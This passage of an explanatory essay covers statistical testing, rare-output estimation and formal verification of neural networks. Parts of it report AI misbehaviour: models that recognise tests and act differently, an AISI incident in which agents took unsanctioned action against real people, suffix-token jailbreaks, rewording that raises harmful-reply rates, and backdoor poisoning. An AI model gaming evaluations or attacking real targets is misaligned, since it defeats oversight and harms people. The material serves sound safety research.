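Wiesbrock's remedy is a probabilistic model of the operating domain. For an automatic train, the modeller lists what can occur, such as types of track, signals, weather and people, and divides each into classes. There are too many combinations to estimate a probability for each, so the modeller specifies how common each property is on its own and adds simple rules for how properties depend on one another, such as summer being warmer than winter. An algorithm computes a full distribution from these, and a program draws test cases from it. Testers can also reweight old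 results to match the distribution, as in the calculation for dogs and cats.

The target failure rate then determines how many tests to run. For a rate of one in 1,000, the $3/p$ rule asks for 3,000 tests without a failure. That is a hard test even for a good system: one that fails only once in 2,000 inputs would get through it just 22% of the time. Wiesbrock gives a standard formula that also limits the chance of rejecting a good system. For small failure rates, it comes to about

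$$n \ge \left(\frac{u\sqrt{p} + v\sqrt{p_0}}{p_0 - p}\right)^2,$$

where $p_0$ is the highest acceptable failure rate and $p$ is the rate the developer expects. The number $u$ grows as the tester allows a smaller chance of rejecting a good system, and $v$ does the same for accepting a bad one. For $p_0 = 0.001$ and $p = 0.0005$, with a 5% chance of each kind of error, $u$ and $v$ are both 1.645 and $n$ is about 31,500.

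An average failure rate can also be acceptable even when the rate for one group is not. Wiesbrock imagines a train that is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. If it missed one light-skinned person in 10 billion but one dark-skinned person in 50 million, and the two groups were equally common, the average would be about one in 100 million. Testers should therefore draw a separate sample for each group and apply the target to each.

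The frequencies in such a model are partly guesses. Wiesbrock reports that even rough estimates gave much better results than combinatorial testing, which is plausible when the aim is to estimate accuracy. But a representative sample contains few unusual combinations, so the 27 tests would still be useful to the depot for finding faults, as long as it doesn't report their results as the error rate in use.

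### A small example of importance sampling

Importance sampling lets a tester concentrate on unusual inputs and still estimate the failure rate in use. Suppose one parcel in 10,000 has a wet label, and the classifier misreads 20% of wet digits but no dry ones. The classifier's failure probability is then $0.0001 \times 0.2 = 0.00002$, or two in 100,000. A random sample of 1,000 digits would have a 98% chance of containing no failures.

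The tester instead collects wet labels and makes them half of the 1,000 tests. About 100 of the 500 wet digits fail. Wet digits are 5,000 times as common in the test as in use, so each failure counts as only 1/5,000 of a failure, and the estimate is

$$\frac{100 \times 0.0002}{1{,}000} = 0.00002.$$

In general, if $Q$ is the distribution in use and $R$ is the one the tester draws from,

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{Q(x_i)}{R(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ fails}],$$

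where the last term is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The typical error in this example is about 10% of the true value. Ordinary random sampling would need about 5.5 million digits to do as well.

The method depends on the tester knowing roughly which inputs cause failures. Suppose the classifier also misreads 20% of digits in green ink, which is as rare as a wet label, and the tester doesn't know this. This doubles the true failure probability. About 99% of the time, the 1,000 tests will contain no green-ink failure and the estimate will be half the true value. In the remaining 1%, a single green-ink failure counts almost 10,000 times as much as a wet-label failure and makes the estimate far too high. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but the depot will probably run the test only once.

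### Rare outputs of language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested such methods on language models with one, two or four layers. Wu and Hilton drew each token of the prompt independently from a fixed distribution and estimated the probability that the model's top choice for the next token would be a particular rare token. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured these by running each model on about 4.3 billion prompts per distribution, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

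"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests two kinds of importance sampling, both of which use gradients to favor prompt tokens that make the rare output token more likely. It also tests extrapolating from the model's activations, which doesn't require finding any prompt that produces the rare token. One version splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats the parts as independent. Recombining parts from different prompts can turn 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

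Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and extrapolation also beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still consider extrapolation worth pursuing, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find a failing input. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns an input into a scrambled code. Estimating how often a given code will appear is easy, even though finding an input that produces it is infeasible.

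These experiments are very different from real use. Prompts made of independent tokens are mostly nonsense, and a developer worried about a single token could block it.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied whole replies from larger models. They kept the prompt fixed and estimated how often the model's random choice of words would lead to a harmful reply. They began with 313 harmful requests that used no jailbreak, sampled 10,000 replies to each from five models, and used another language model to judge the replies.

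| Model | Requests with a harmful reply when the model always picks its likeliest next token | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A developer who tested each request once would have thought four of these models refused nearly everything.

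To avoid sampling 10,000 replies each time, Angell and colleagues made a copy of each model that gave harmful replies more often. They calculated the difference between the model's average activations on safe and unsafe examples, then added it to the copy's activations as it generated text. They sampled replies from the copy and weighted each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy, both of which can be calculated exactly. For example, a harmful reply with a probability of one in 100 from the copy and one in 100,000 from the original counts as a thousandth of a harmful reply.

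A copy that differs too much from the original gives unreliable estimates, because a few replies with huge weights can dominate them. Angell and colleagues therefore blended the copy with the original, or used the copy to generate only the first few words. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the best settings.

The estimates generally agreed with those from ordinary sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The comparison is weakest for the rarest replies, where the savings matter most. If a harmful reply has a probability of one in 1,000, it will appear about ten times in 10,000 ordinary samples, and a count of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000. Angell and colleagues left requests out of the comparison if ordinary sampling found no harmful replies. For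 one request to Phi-4, the method gave a probability of five in a trillion, which is too low to check with any practical number of ordinary samples.

The method also requires access to the weights, and the judge's mistakes affect its estimates. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, the method can't measure a true failure rate of one in a million.

Innocuous rewording greatly changed the estimated chance of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to get past the safeguards. For a question about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful reply rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the most harmful rewording. Picking the highest of 25 estimates could exaggerate such effects, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with high estimates produced harmful replies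 after far fewer attempts. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when other people phrase the same request differently.

### Forecasting the worst query

To estimate the risk from many queries, a developer needs to know how bad the worst of them will be. Jones and colleagues start with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This is more informative than a single pass or fail, because two queries may both get a refusal when tried once, even though one would produce the behaviour once in 100 attempts and the other once in a billion.

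Let $p(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large $n$ it roughly follows

$$-\ln p(n) = C\,n^{-k}.$$

They fit $C$ and $k$ to the ten highest-scoring queries in a test and extend the curve to larger $n$. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and gets the top two rows of this table. In those rows, $-\ln p$ falls by a third when $n$ grows tenfold. The other rows show what happens if that pattern continues.

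| Share of queries | $-\ln p$ | Chance of a harmful reply | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| One in 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| One in 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| One in 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The developer would almost certainly see no harmful reply in the test, but should expect 100,000 queries to include one that elicits a harmful reply about once in 60 attempts. Even if each of the 100,000 queries had only a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful reply, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did.

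Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against the 100,000 queries generated for each dangerous substance. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Over a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72% were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Underestimates of the danger give developers false confidence, and the simpler method produced them 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

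Most of these results concern the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which Jones and colleagues could compute without sampling. In a smaller experiment, they sampled replies and checked for a key word from the instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time. Angell and colleagues' reweighting method could make such realistic measurements possible with much less computation.

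The forecasts covered deployments at most about a thousand times the size of the test. Forecasting failures for a service with billions of queries would require extending the curve much further, and nobody has checked whether it keeps its shape at that scale. Fitting only ten points also makes the result sensitive to which queries are in the test.

### Audits that can stop at any time

Human auditors usually try a few cases, test more of the kind the system struggles with, and stop when they are convinced, rather than drawing tests at random. This is sensible, but it invalidates ordinary significance tests, which assume a plan fixed in advance. An auditor who keeps checking an ordinary p-value as results come in will eventually get a "significant" result even if the system is fine.

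*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to draw valid conclusions from an adaptive audit by testing two opposing null hypotheses. The model's null hypothesis is that no failure mode exists, meaning that the system's average score is at least $q$ in every group containing at least a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs. The auditor's null hypothesis is that the auditor's strategy will find a failing group within a budget of $m$ cases and keep testing it. The system fails the audit if the model's hypothesis is rejected and passes if the auditor's is rejected.

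The evidence takes the form of a bet. Suppose the required accuracy is 90%, and the auditor suspects that it is only 70% for faint digits. The auditor starts with one dollar and tests faint digits one at a time. A correct answer multiplies the money by $0.7/0.9 \approx 0.78$, and a wrong one multiplies it by $0.3/0.1 = 3$. If the true accuracy is 90%, the average multiplier is

$$0.9 \times \frac{0.7}{0.9} + 0.1 \times \frac{0.3}{0.1} = 1,$$

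so the auditor can't expect to gain. With higher accuracy, the auditor loses money on average. Switching to another group or stopping early doesn't help either, because every bet is fair or unfavourable if the system meets the standard everywhere. The chance of ever turning one dollar into 20 is therefore at most one in 20, however often the auditor looks at the total. Four wrong answers in nine cases would bring it to about 23 dollars, enough to reject the model's hypothesis at the 5% level.

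An audit can fail a bad system much faster than it can pass a good one. To show that the system has passed, the auditor bets the other way, but only after reaching the budget $m$. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully do this earlier, because the auditor might still find a failing group. If the auditor bets that accuracy is 95%, each correct answer multiplies the money by only about 1.06, so it takes 56 correct answers in a row to reach 20 dollars.

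Zhou and colleagues tried the method on a system that extracts information about patients' circumstances from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% depending on the category. When the required accuracy was 83%, an auditing program that learned from earlier answers concentrated on the weak categories without being told what the categories were. In separate experiments with science questions, an auditor who already knew the weak area needed only 15 to 25 cases to reject the model's hypothesis.

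A pass shows only that one auditor's strategy found no failing group. In the science experiments, less capable strategies often passed systems that had one. A pass supports a wider claim of robustness only if the strategy would eventually find any failing group that exists, and the budget is large enough. Even then, the claim doesn't cover groups smaller than $\epsilon$, which was 5% in the experiments. The digit classifier with the white-square backdoor could pass, because hardly any ordinary parcels carry a white square. The method does give auditors the kind of statistics that Owotogbe and colleagues ask for in testing where earlier results guide the choice of tests.

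### When use stops resembling the tests

All these estimates assume that the test inputs resemble the inputs the system receives in use, or that the tester knows how to reweight them. Jones and colleagues explicitly draw their test and deployment queries from the same distribution. Angell and colleagues made the same assumption when they checked their forecasts, because they split the reworded requests at random into a test group and a deployment group. Rewordings of the same request therefore landed in both groups, which made forecasting easier than it would be for a new product.

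The queries real users send change over time. Users bring new tasks as models improve, and a new app may phrase the same request differently, which can matter a great deal because models are sensitive to rewording. Developers can partly correct for this by repeating the estimates on recent queries.

Attackers deliberately choose inputs that differ from the test distribution. Someone who finds a rewording that gets a harmful reply 28% of the time can send it ten times and have a 96% chance of getting at least one.

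A model can also make test results misleading by recognising a test and behaving differently. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, names this as an important limitation of its experiments on whether models sabotage research. The problem is worse than an ordinary shift between test and deployment inputs. If a model misbehaves only when nothing suggests a test, the failing inputs have zero probability in the test, so no reweighting or number of extra tests will reveal them.

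Testers also find it hard to tell whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 during a cybersecurity test with open internet access and some safety filters off. They discovered that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Suppose testers replayed such a scenario and told the model that its target was a real person. If the model believed them and attacked just as often, that would be evidence against the idea that it attacks only because it thinks the exercise is a simulation. If a different model attacked less often but also remarked that it was being tested, the lower attack rate alone wouldn't show whether it was safer or had behaved better because it recognised the test.

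Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input the model might receive in use. The probability of misbehaviour would then be tiny but no longer zero, and a good enough estimation method could detect it. Such a method would have to work for long sequences of actions by large models, whereas theirs has been shown to work only for single tokens from models with at most four layers.

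## Proofs that cover every input in a region

Even thorough sampling can miss an input that fails. A certificate is a proof that no input in a stated perturbation set fails. Verifiers, the programs that search for certificates, calculate with ranges of numbers instead of one input at a time.

### Calculating with ranges

Take a small network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which can each be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. It computes

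$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = 0.3 - h_1 - h_2.$$

The claim is that $y$ is positive for every one of the infinitely many inputs.

The simplest proof method, interval bound propagation, tracks the lowest and highest value that each quantity could take. Here $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and so does $x_2 - x_1$. After the ReLU, $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 0.2, so $y$ is at least $0.3 - 0.2 - 0.2 = -0.1$. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. It allows for $h_1$ and $h_2$ reaching 0.2 at the same time, which can't happen because $x_1$ and $x_2$ can't each be larger than the other.

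The verifier can fix this by splitting the problem into two cases. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $h_2 = 0$ and $h_1$ is at most 0.2, so $y$ is at least 0.1. If $x_1 < x_2$, the same holds with $h_1$ and $h_2$ swapped. Every input belongs to one of the two cases, so $y$ is at least 0.1 everywhere.

A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete, since in this example they give neither. Adding splits makes the method complete for ReLU networks, because a network is linear once the verifier has fixed which units are on. However, each split can double the number of cases, which is expected because the problem is NP-hard.

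Better bounds reduce the need for splits. In linear bound propagation, the verifier bounds each unit by straight lines instead of fixed numbers. If $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

for any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. With $l = -0.2$ and $u = 0.2$, the upper line is $z/2 + 0.1$. So $h_1$ is at most $(x_1 - x_2)/2 + 0.1$, and $h_2$ is at most $(x_2 - x_1)/2 + 0.1$. The inputs cancel when we add these, which leaves $h_1 + h_2 \le 0.2$ and $y \ge 0.1$ without any split.

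Lines are not always enough. Write $d$ for $x_1 - x_2$ and consider a different output,

$$y' = 0.12 - \max(0, d) + 2\max(0,\, d - 0.1).$$

The true minimum of $y'$ is 0.02, at $d = 0.1$. A slope of 0 for the second unit's lower line gives the verifier only $y' \ge -0.08$. The best slope, ¼, gives $y' \ge -0.03$, which still doesn't prove that $y'$ is positive. So the verifier splits the range of $d$ at 0. When $d \le 0$, both units output 0 and $y' = 0.12$. When $d \ge 0$, the first unit outputs exactly $d$, and a slope of ½ for the second gives $y' \ge 0.12 - d + (d - 0.1) = 0.02$.

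This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound, stops if the bound proves the claim, and otherwise splits the problem and bounds each part. It doesn't need to split a part once it has proved the claim there, so it often examines only a tiny fraction of the possible on-off combinations.

### The verification competition

Researchers compare verifiers every year in a public competition. In 2025, seven verifiers competed on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Each benchmark is a set of problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark counted as regular if at least half the participants voted for it.

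A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earned nothing if it ran out of time, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. Guessing would therefore raise a tool's score on average only if it guessed right more than 15 times out of 16. The organisers scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100.

The next competition, in July 2026, had 24 regular and six extended benchmarks, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The table gives results on the regular benchmarks for the 2025 tools and the 2026 runner-up. The problems changed between the years, so the percentages don't measure progress.

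| Tool | Score in 2025 (maximum 1,600) | Share of 2,699 problems settled | Score in 2026 (maximum 2,400) | Share of 3,373 problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 95% | 2,344.0 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 2,278.6 | 92% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 90% | 1,725.5 | 78% |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 78% | 1,813.6 | 79% |
| CORA | 987.2 | 69% | 1,055.5 | 53% |
| NNV | 796.4 | 41% | 1,149.5 | 59% |
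| nnenum | 740.3 | 59% | 489.3 | 41% |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 53% | 450.8 | 17% |

The winner in both years, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on a graphics processor. It chooses the slopes of those bounds by following a gradient, much as an attacker chooses pixel changes. Vibecheck came close in its first year, although its two developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

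Verifiers have become much faster on some problems. When Katz and colleagues first checked properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 problems on these networks, with a limit of about two minutes each. Although 3-SAT is NP-hard, three tools also solved all 100 problems that the organisers had made by turning 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables into networks.

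The overall percentages make the tools look better than they are, though. In 2025, 1,080 of the 2,699 problems came from one benchmark with a very small network. The team behind α,β-CROWN also proposed several of the benchmarks. In the 2026 contest, a deliberately simple tool settled 46% of the problems by running a standard gradient attack and then trying linear bounds without splitting.

The limits of these proofs are clearer on harder problems. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained to make proofs easier. The better of two such networks classified 57.19% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. For 35.49% of the photographs, α,β-CROWN could certify that the answer stayed correct under any change of up to 8/255 per colour value. The most robust network on the RobustBench leaderboard classifies 75.28% correctly under attack at the same radius, so a developer who insists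 on proof currently has to accept a much less accurate classifier. For another of the networks trained for easier proofs, at a smaller radius, the verifier could not reach a result on 14% of the photographs after 1,000 seconds on each.

Verifiers can also be wrong. SobolBox reports a property as proved when its samples suggest that it holds, so it isn't sound even in theory. Other tools use sound methods but contain bugs. One 2025 benchmark consisted of 50 problems with hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50, but NeuralSAT reported 12 as proved and CORA reported 18, and both tools received points for these wrong answers. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

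### The distance to language models

The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million weights. Moonshot AI's language model Kimi K2, published in 2025, has about a trillion, or 7,000 times as many. The leading American companies don't publish the sizes of their models.

Even this comparison overstates what verifiers can do. The 2025 benchmark had only 18 problems for VGGNet-16, and some of them allowed just one pixel to change. Language models also use transformers, which are harder to bound than plain ReLU networks. The competition has a benchmark of small transformers that classify photographs. The largest has 76,000 weights, and Kimi K2 is about 13 million times as large. In 2025 the winner settled 62.5% of those problems, with each colour value allowed to change by only 1/255. The benchmark's designers had left out photographs that were easy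 to certify or to attack, so the share for ordinary photographs would be higher.

Of the competition's benchmarks, safeNLP comes closest to language. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden units then sorts the lists into two classes. One task is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting lists. The verifier had to prove that the small network assigned every point in the box to the right class.

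α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these problems in 2025, with 433 proofs and 647 counterexamples. But a counterexample here is a list of numbers, and there may be no sentence that produces it. A proof has the opposite weakness, because a new rewording may land outside the box. And nobody has verified the language model that produces the numbers.

### Voting over noisy copies

A verifier has to follow the calculation inside a network, so verifying a large network takes a lot of computation. Randomised smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard guarantee for this method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

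To classify a picture, the system makes many copies and adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel. It runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. Suppose the network gives the top answer on a noisy copy with probability $p$, which must be more than ½. Then the vote has the same winner for every picture within a distance of

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

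where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and $r$ is 1.16.

The guarantee works because moving the picture a short way moves the cloud of noisy copies with it, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily. The worst network would switch its answer along a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. Even for that network, moving the picture by $s$ lowers the top answer's probability from $p$ only to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - s/\sigma)$. In the example, this network's top answer would still have a probability of 91% after a move of 0.5, and would drop to 50% only at 1.16.

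Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so the system estimates it from a sample and the certificate has a confidence level. If 1,000 noisy copies all come out as 7, then $p$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23. With 100,000 copies that all agree, the radius grows to 1.91, and a radius of 2.5 would take about 24 million. At this confidence level, the procedure may issue a false certificate for up to one picture in 1,000.

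The radius is a straight-line distance that combines the changes to all pixels. Turning one pixel from black to white is a move of 1, so a radius of 1.16 covers it. Adding a white square of nine pixels to a black background is a move of 3, which is outside the radius. If all 784 pixels of a digit change equally, the radius allows only about 0.04 each, compared with the 0.3 that Zhang and colleagues used. On a photograph with 150,528 colour values, it allows 0.003 each, which is less than one grey level.

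More noise gives a larger radius for the same $p$, but it makes pictures harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues certified the correct answer at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of photographs from ImageNet, a large standard collection. The certificates apply only to the voting system, so a company that wants the guarantee has to run its network many times for each answer.

In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed a similar way to protect a text assistant from one kind of jailbreak, in which an attacker adds meaningless tokens to the end of a harmful prompt so that a filter fails to detect it. The defence, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the full prompt, then with the last token removed, then the last two, and so on up to, say, 20. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version as harmful. If the attacker added at most 20 tokens,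 one of the versions is the original harmful prompt, so erase-and-check catches at least as many of these prompts as the filter would catch without the attack.

That proof holds for a filter of any size, but the region it covers is narrow. If the attacker can insert 20 tokens anywhere in a prompt of 100, the defence has to check more than $10^{22}$ versions. The defence also can't help when someone rewrites the request as a poem, since deleting tokens won't restore the original wording. A harmless prompt now has 21 chances to set off a false alarm.

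### Voting against poisoned data

Voting can also give a certificate against data poisoning. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi developed the method in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020). Suppose a developer divides the training pictures into 1,000 separate parts, trains one digit classifier on each part and lets the classifiers vote. For one picture, 620 vote for 7, 300 vote for 1, and the other 80 votes are spread among the remaining digits.

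Each training picture belongs to only one part, so altering it can affect only one classifier. At worst, that classifier switches its vote from 7 to 1, which cuts the lead by two. If an attacker alters 159 pictures, the count could be 461 to 459, and the answer is still 7. Altering 160 could produce a tie. In general, the answer cannot change if the number of altered examples is less than half the lead.

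This guarantee covers every possible way of altering 159 pictures, including adding white squares and false labels. It holds even if the picture being classified carries the trigger and the attacker knows everything about the training procedure. But the developer has to fix the random seeds so that each classifier depends only on its own part of the data. If a picture's contents decide which part it goes into, altering it can move it from one part to another. The alteration then affects two classifiers, so the same vote withstands only 79 alterations.

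The main drawback is lower accuracy. With MNIST's 60,000 training pictures, each classifier would learn from only 60. That is tolerable for digits, and Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test pictures against more than 500 inserted training pictures. CIFAR-10 photographs are harder to learn from small samples, and there they could certify at least half against only nine insertions.

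In theory, such a vote could stop the attack by Souly and colleagues, who planted backdoors in language models with 250 poisoned documents. A lead of more than 500 votes among 1,000 models would be enough. But each model would learn from a thousandth of the text, and the company would have to run all of them for every token. It couldn't save money by starting them all from one pretrained model, because a poisoned document in that model's training data could affect every vote.

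### What a proof leaves out

A certificate covers only the inputs in its region, and that region can be very small. One of the competition's benchmarks, for a robot that recognises objects in a room, covers camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre, and any working robot will move its camera further than that.

Researchers can choose more realistic regions. In another benchmark, a second network produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier has to prove that the classifier labels all of them correctly. Only experiments can show whether these versions resemble real slanted handwriting. For systems with few inputs, a proof can cover every state within the system's stated limits. One benchmark requires such proofs for control tasks with two to six variables, and α,β-CROWN settled all 12 of its problems in 2025.

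A proof can also be correct but establish the wrong property. For an image classifier, the property is usually that the answer stays the same for every input near a given picture. A classifier with the white-square backdoor could have this property for every picture in the test set, because adding the square takes a picture outside the region the proof covers.

Rounding is a more technical problem. Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but computers round after each step, so even the order of a sum can matter. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting 100 million from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one type of hardware but not on another. Under the strict scoring rule, NNV came first on the CIFAR-100 benchmark with 190 proofs. When the organisers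 allowed counterexamples an error of one millionth, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong and NNV's score fell to zero.

In 2026 the organisers standardised the software that checks counterexamples, which makes borderline results repeatable but doesn't settle which of them are right. A more thorough solution is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of code with known correct answers for testing tools that do this. Rounding matters little when the margin is large. In the two-input example, $y$ is at least 0.1, and rounding errors are around a millionth of that.

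A certificate applies to one set of weights, so it no longer applies if the developer fine-tunes the network or stores its weights with fewer digits. Sometimes a verifier can allow for changes in advance by treating the weights as ranges too. If the example computes $y = 0.3 - w(h_1 + h_2)$ and $w$ can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1, then $y$ is still at least 0.08. That would cover small storage errors, but not an attacker who can set the weights to anything.

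### Proofs about ordinary software

Proofs have recently gone much further for ordinary programs. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in work with a company called Theorem. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 places where a program can call these libraries, and show that for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

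There are more than $10^{150{,}000{,}000}$ such inputs, so a huge number of inputs alone doesn't make a proof impossible. Proofs about code have an advantage over proofs about neural networks because people wrote the code in steps that each have a purpose, so a prover can reason about one step at a time. "Does not crash" also has an exact meaning, unlike "harmful reply".

The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs and watch for crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Anthropic automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. The proofs run to about 180 million lines. While working on them, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow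 a buffer. This is good evidence that proofs catch failures that heavy testing misses.

The guarantees hold for a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux, so they depend on how well the model matches real machines. A program proven never to crash can also still give wrong answers. In December, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) addressed such logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work. Automated tools rarely detect them.

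The compression library lean-zip, whose proof is written in Lean, shows where bugs can survive. Its main theorem, described in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), is that compressing and then decompressing any input under one gibibyte returns the original data exactly. *who watches the watchers* reports that a tester then had Claude attack the library, which took 105,823,818 test runs over about 19 hours and found four inputs that caused crashes. The most serious bug was a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the library depends on. Another was in a part of the library that nobody had verified. The theorem held, but it doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller, so a program that left all data unchanged would also satisfy it.

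### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to base the safety of advanced AI on proofs. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes the system's surroundings mathematically, a safety specification defines what must not happen, and a verifier has to prove that an AI's output meets the specification before the output can take effect. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, defended it in early 2025 in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI*. Ammann argues that developers of powerful AI should have to meet standards like those for aircraft and nuclear plants, and that testing can't provide that level of assurance. Ammann presents the approach as one that deserves serious investment, not as a complete solution.

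Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that someone still has to show that the world model matches the world, and would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) similarly argues against expecting strong guarantees in the near term, and points out that software engineers have understood the practical limits of verification for decades.

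Ammann replies that a world model has to be true but needn't be exact. For example, it could specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. If that is right, anything proved from it also holds. The reasoning is sound, but a model broad enough to be true may be too vague to prove anything useful. The interval bounds in the two-input example had this fault. The verifier could tighten them because it had the network's equations, but nobody has such equations for a city or a person.

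In the comments on Ammann's post, a critic who appears to be Hatfield-Dodds accuses advocates of pointing to closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but talking about general AI when they discuss importance. Another commenter asks how anyone could write a sound model of human psychology, or a specification that forbids exploiting it. The first critic also thinks monitoring a system that really had a guarantee would be pointless. That objection is weaker, because the guarantee depends on the world model, and an operator would find out through monitoring if the model was wrong.

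Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the proposal, agrees in the comments that verifying large transformers directly is unlikely to be practical. Omohundro instead suggests a gatekeeper that checks the AI's output. The AI must supply a proof that its solution meets the specification, and checking a proof is much easier than finding one. For a machine that makes DNA, the specification could be a list of sequences that a safety board has approved. The board would still have to judge which sequences are dangerous, but nobody would have to define that mathematically.

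Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, proposes a similar approach for software, in which AI writes programs along with proofs that they are correct, and people run those programs instead of the AI. In his experiments, this succeeded for 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. A failed attempt does little harm, because the proof checker rejects it. An error in the specification is more dangerous, because the checker would accept a program that meets the specification but does the wrong thing.

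The critic also called the whole approach "vaporware". That was fair in early 2025, when demonstrations were lacking, but Anthropic's proofs have since provided them for software. The proofs don't resolve the objection about people and natural language, and the critic had already argued that better software security, though welcome, isn't really an agenda for AI safety. Others replied that better security matters a great deal if it stops someone from stealing a powerful model.

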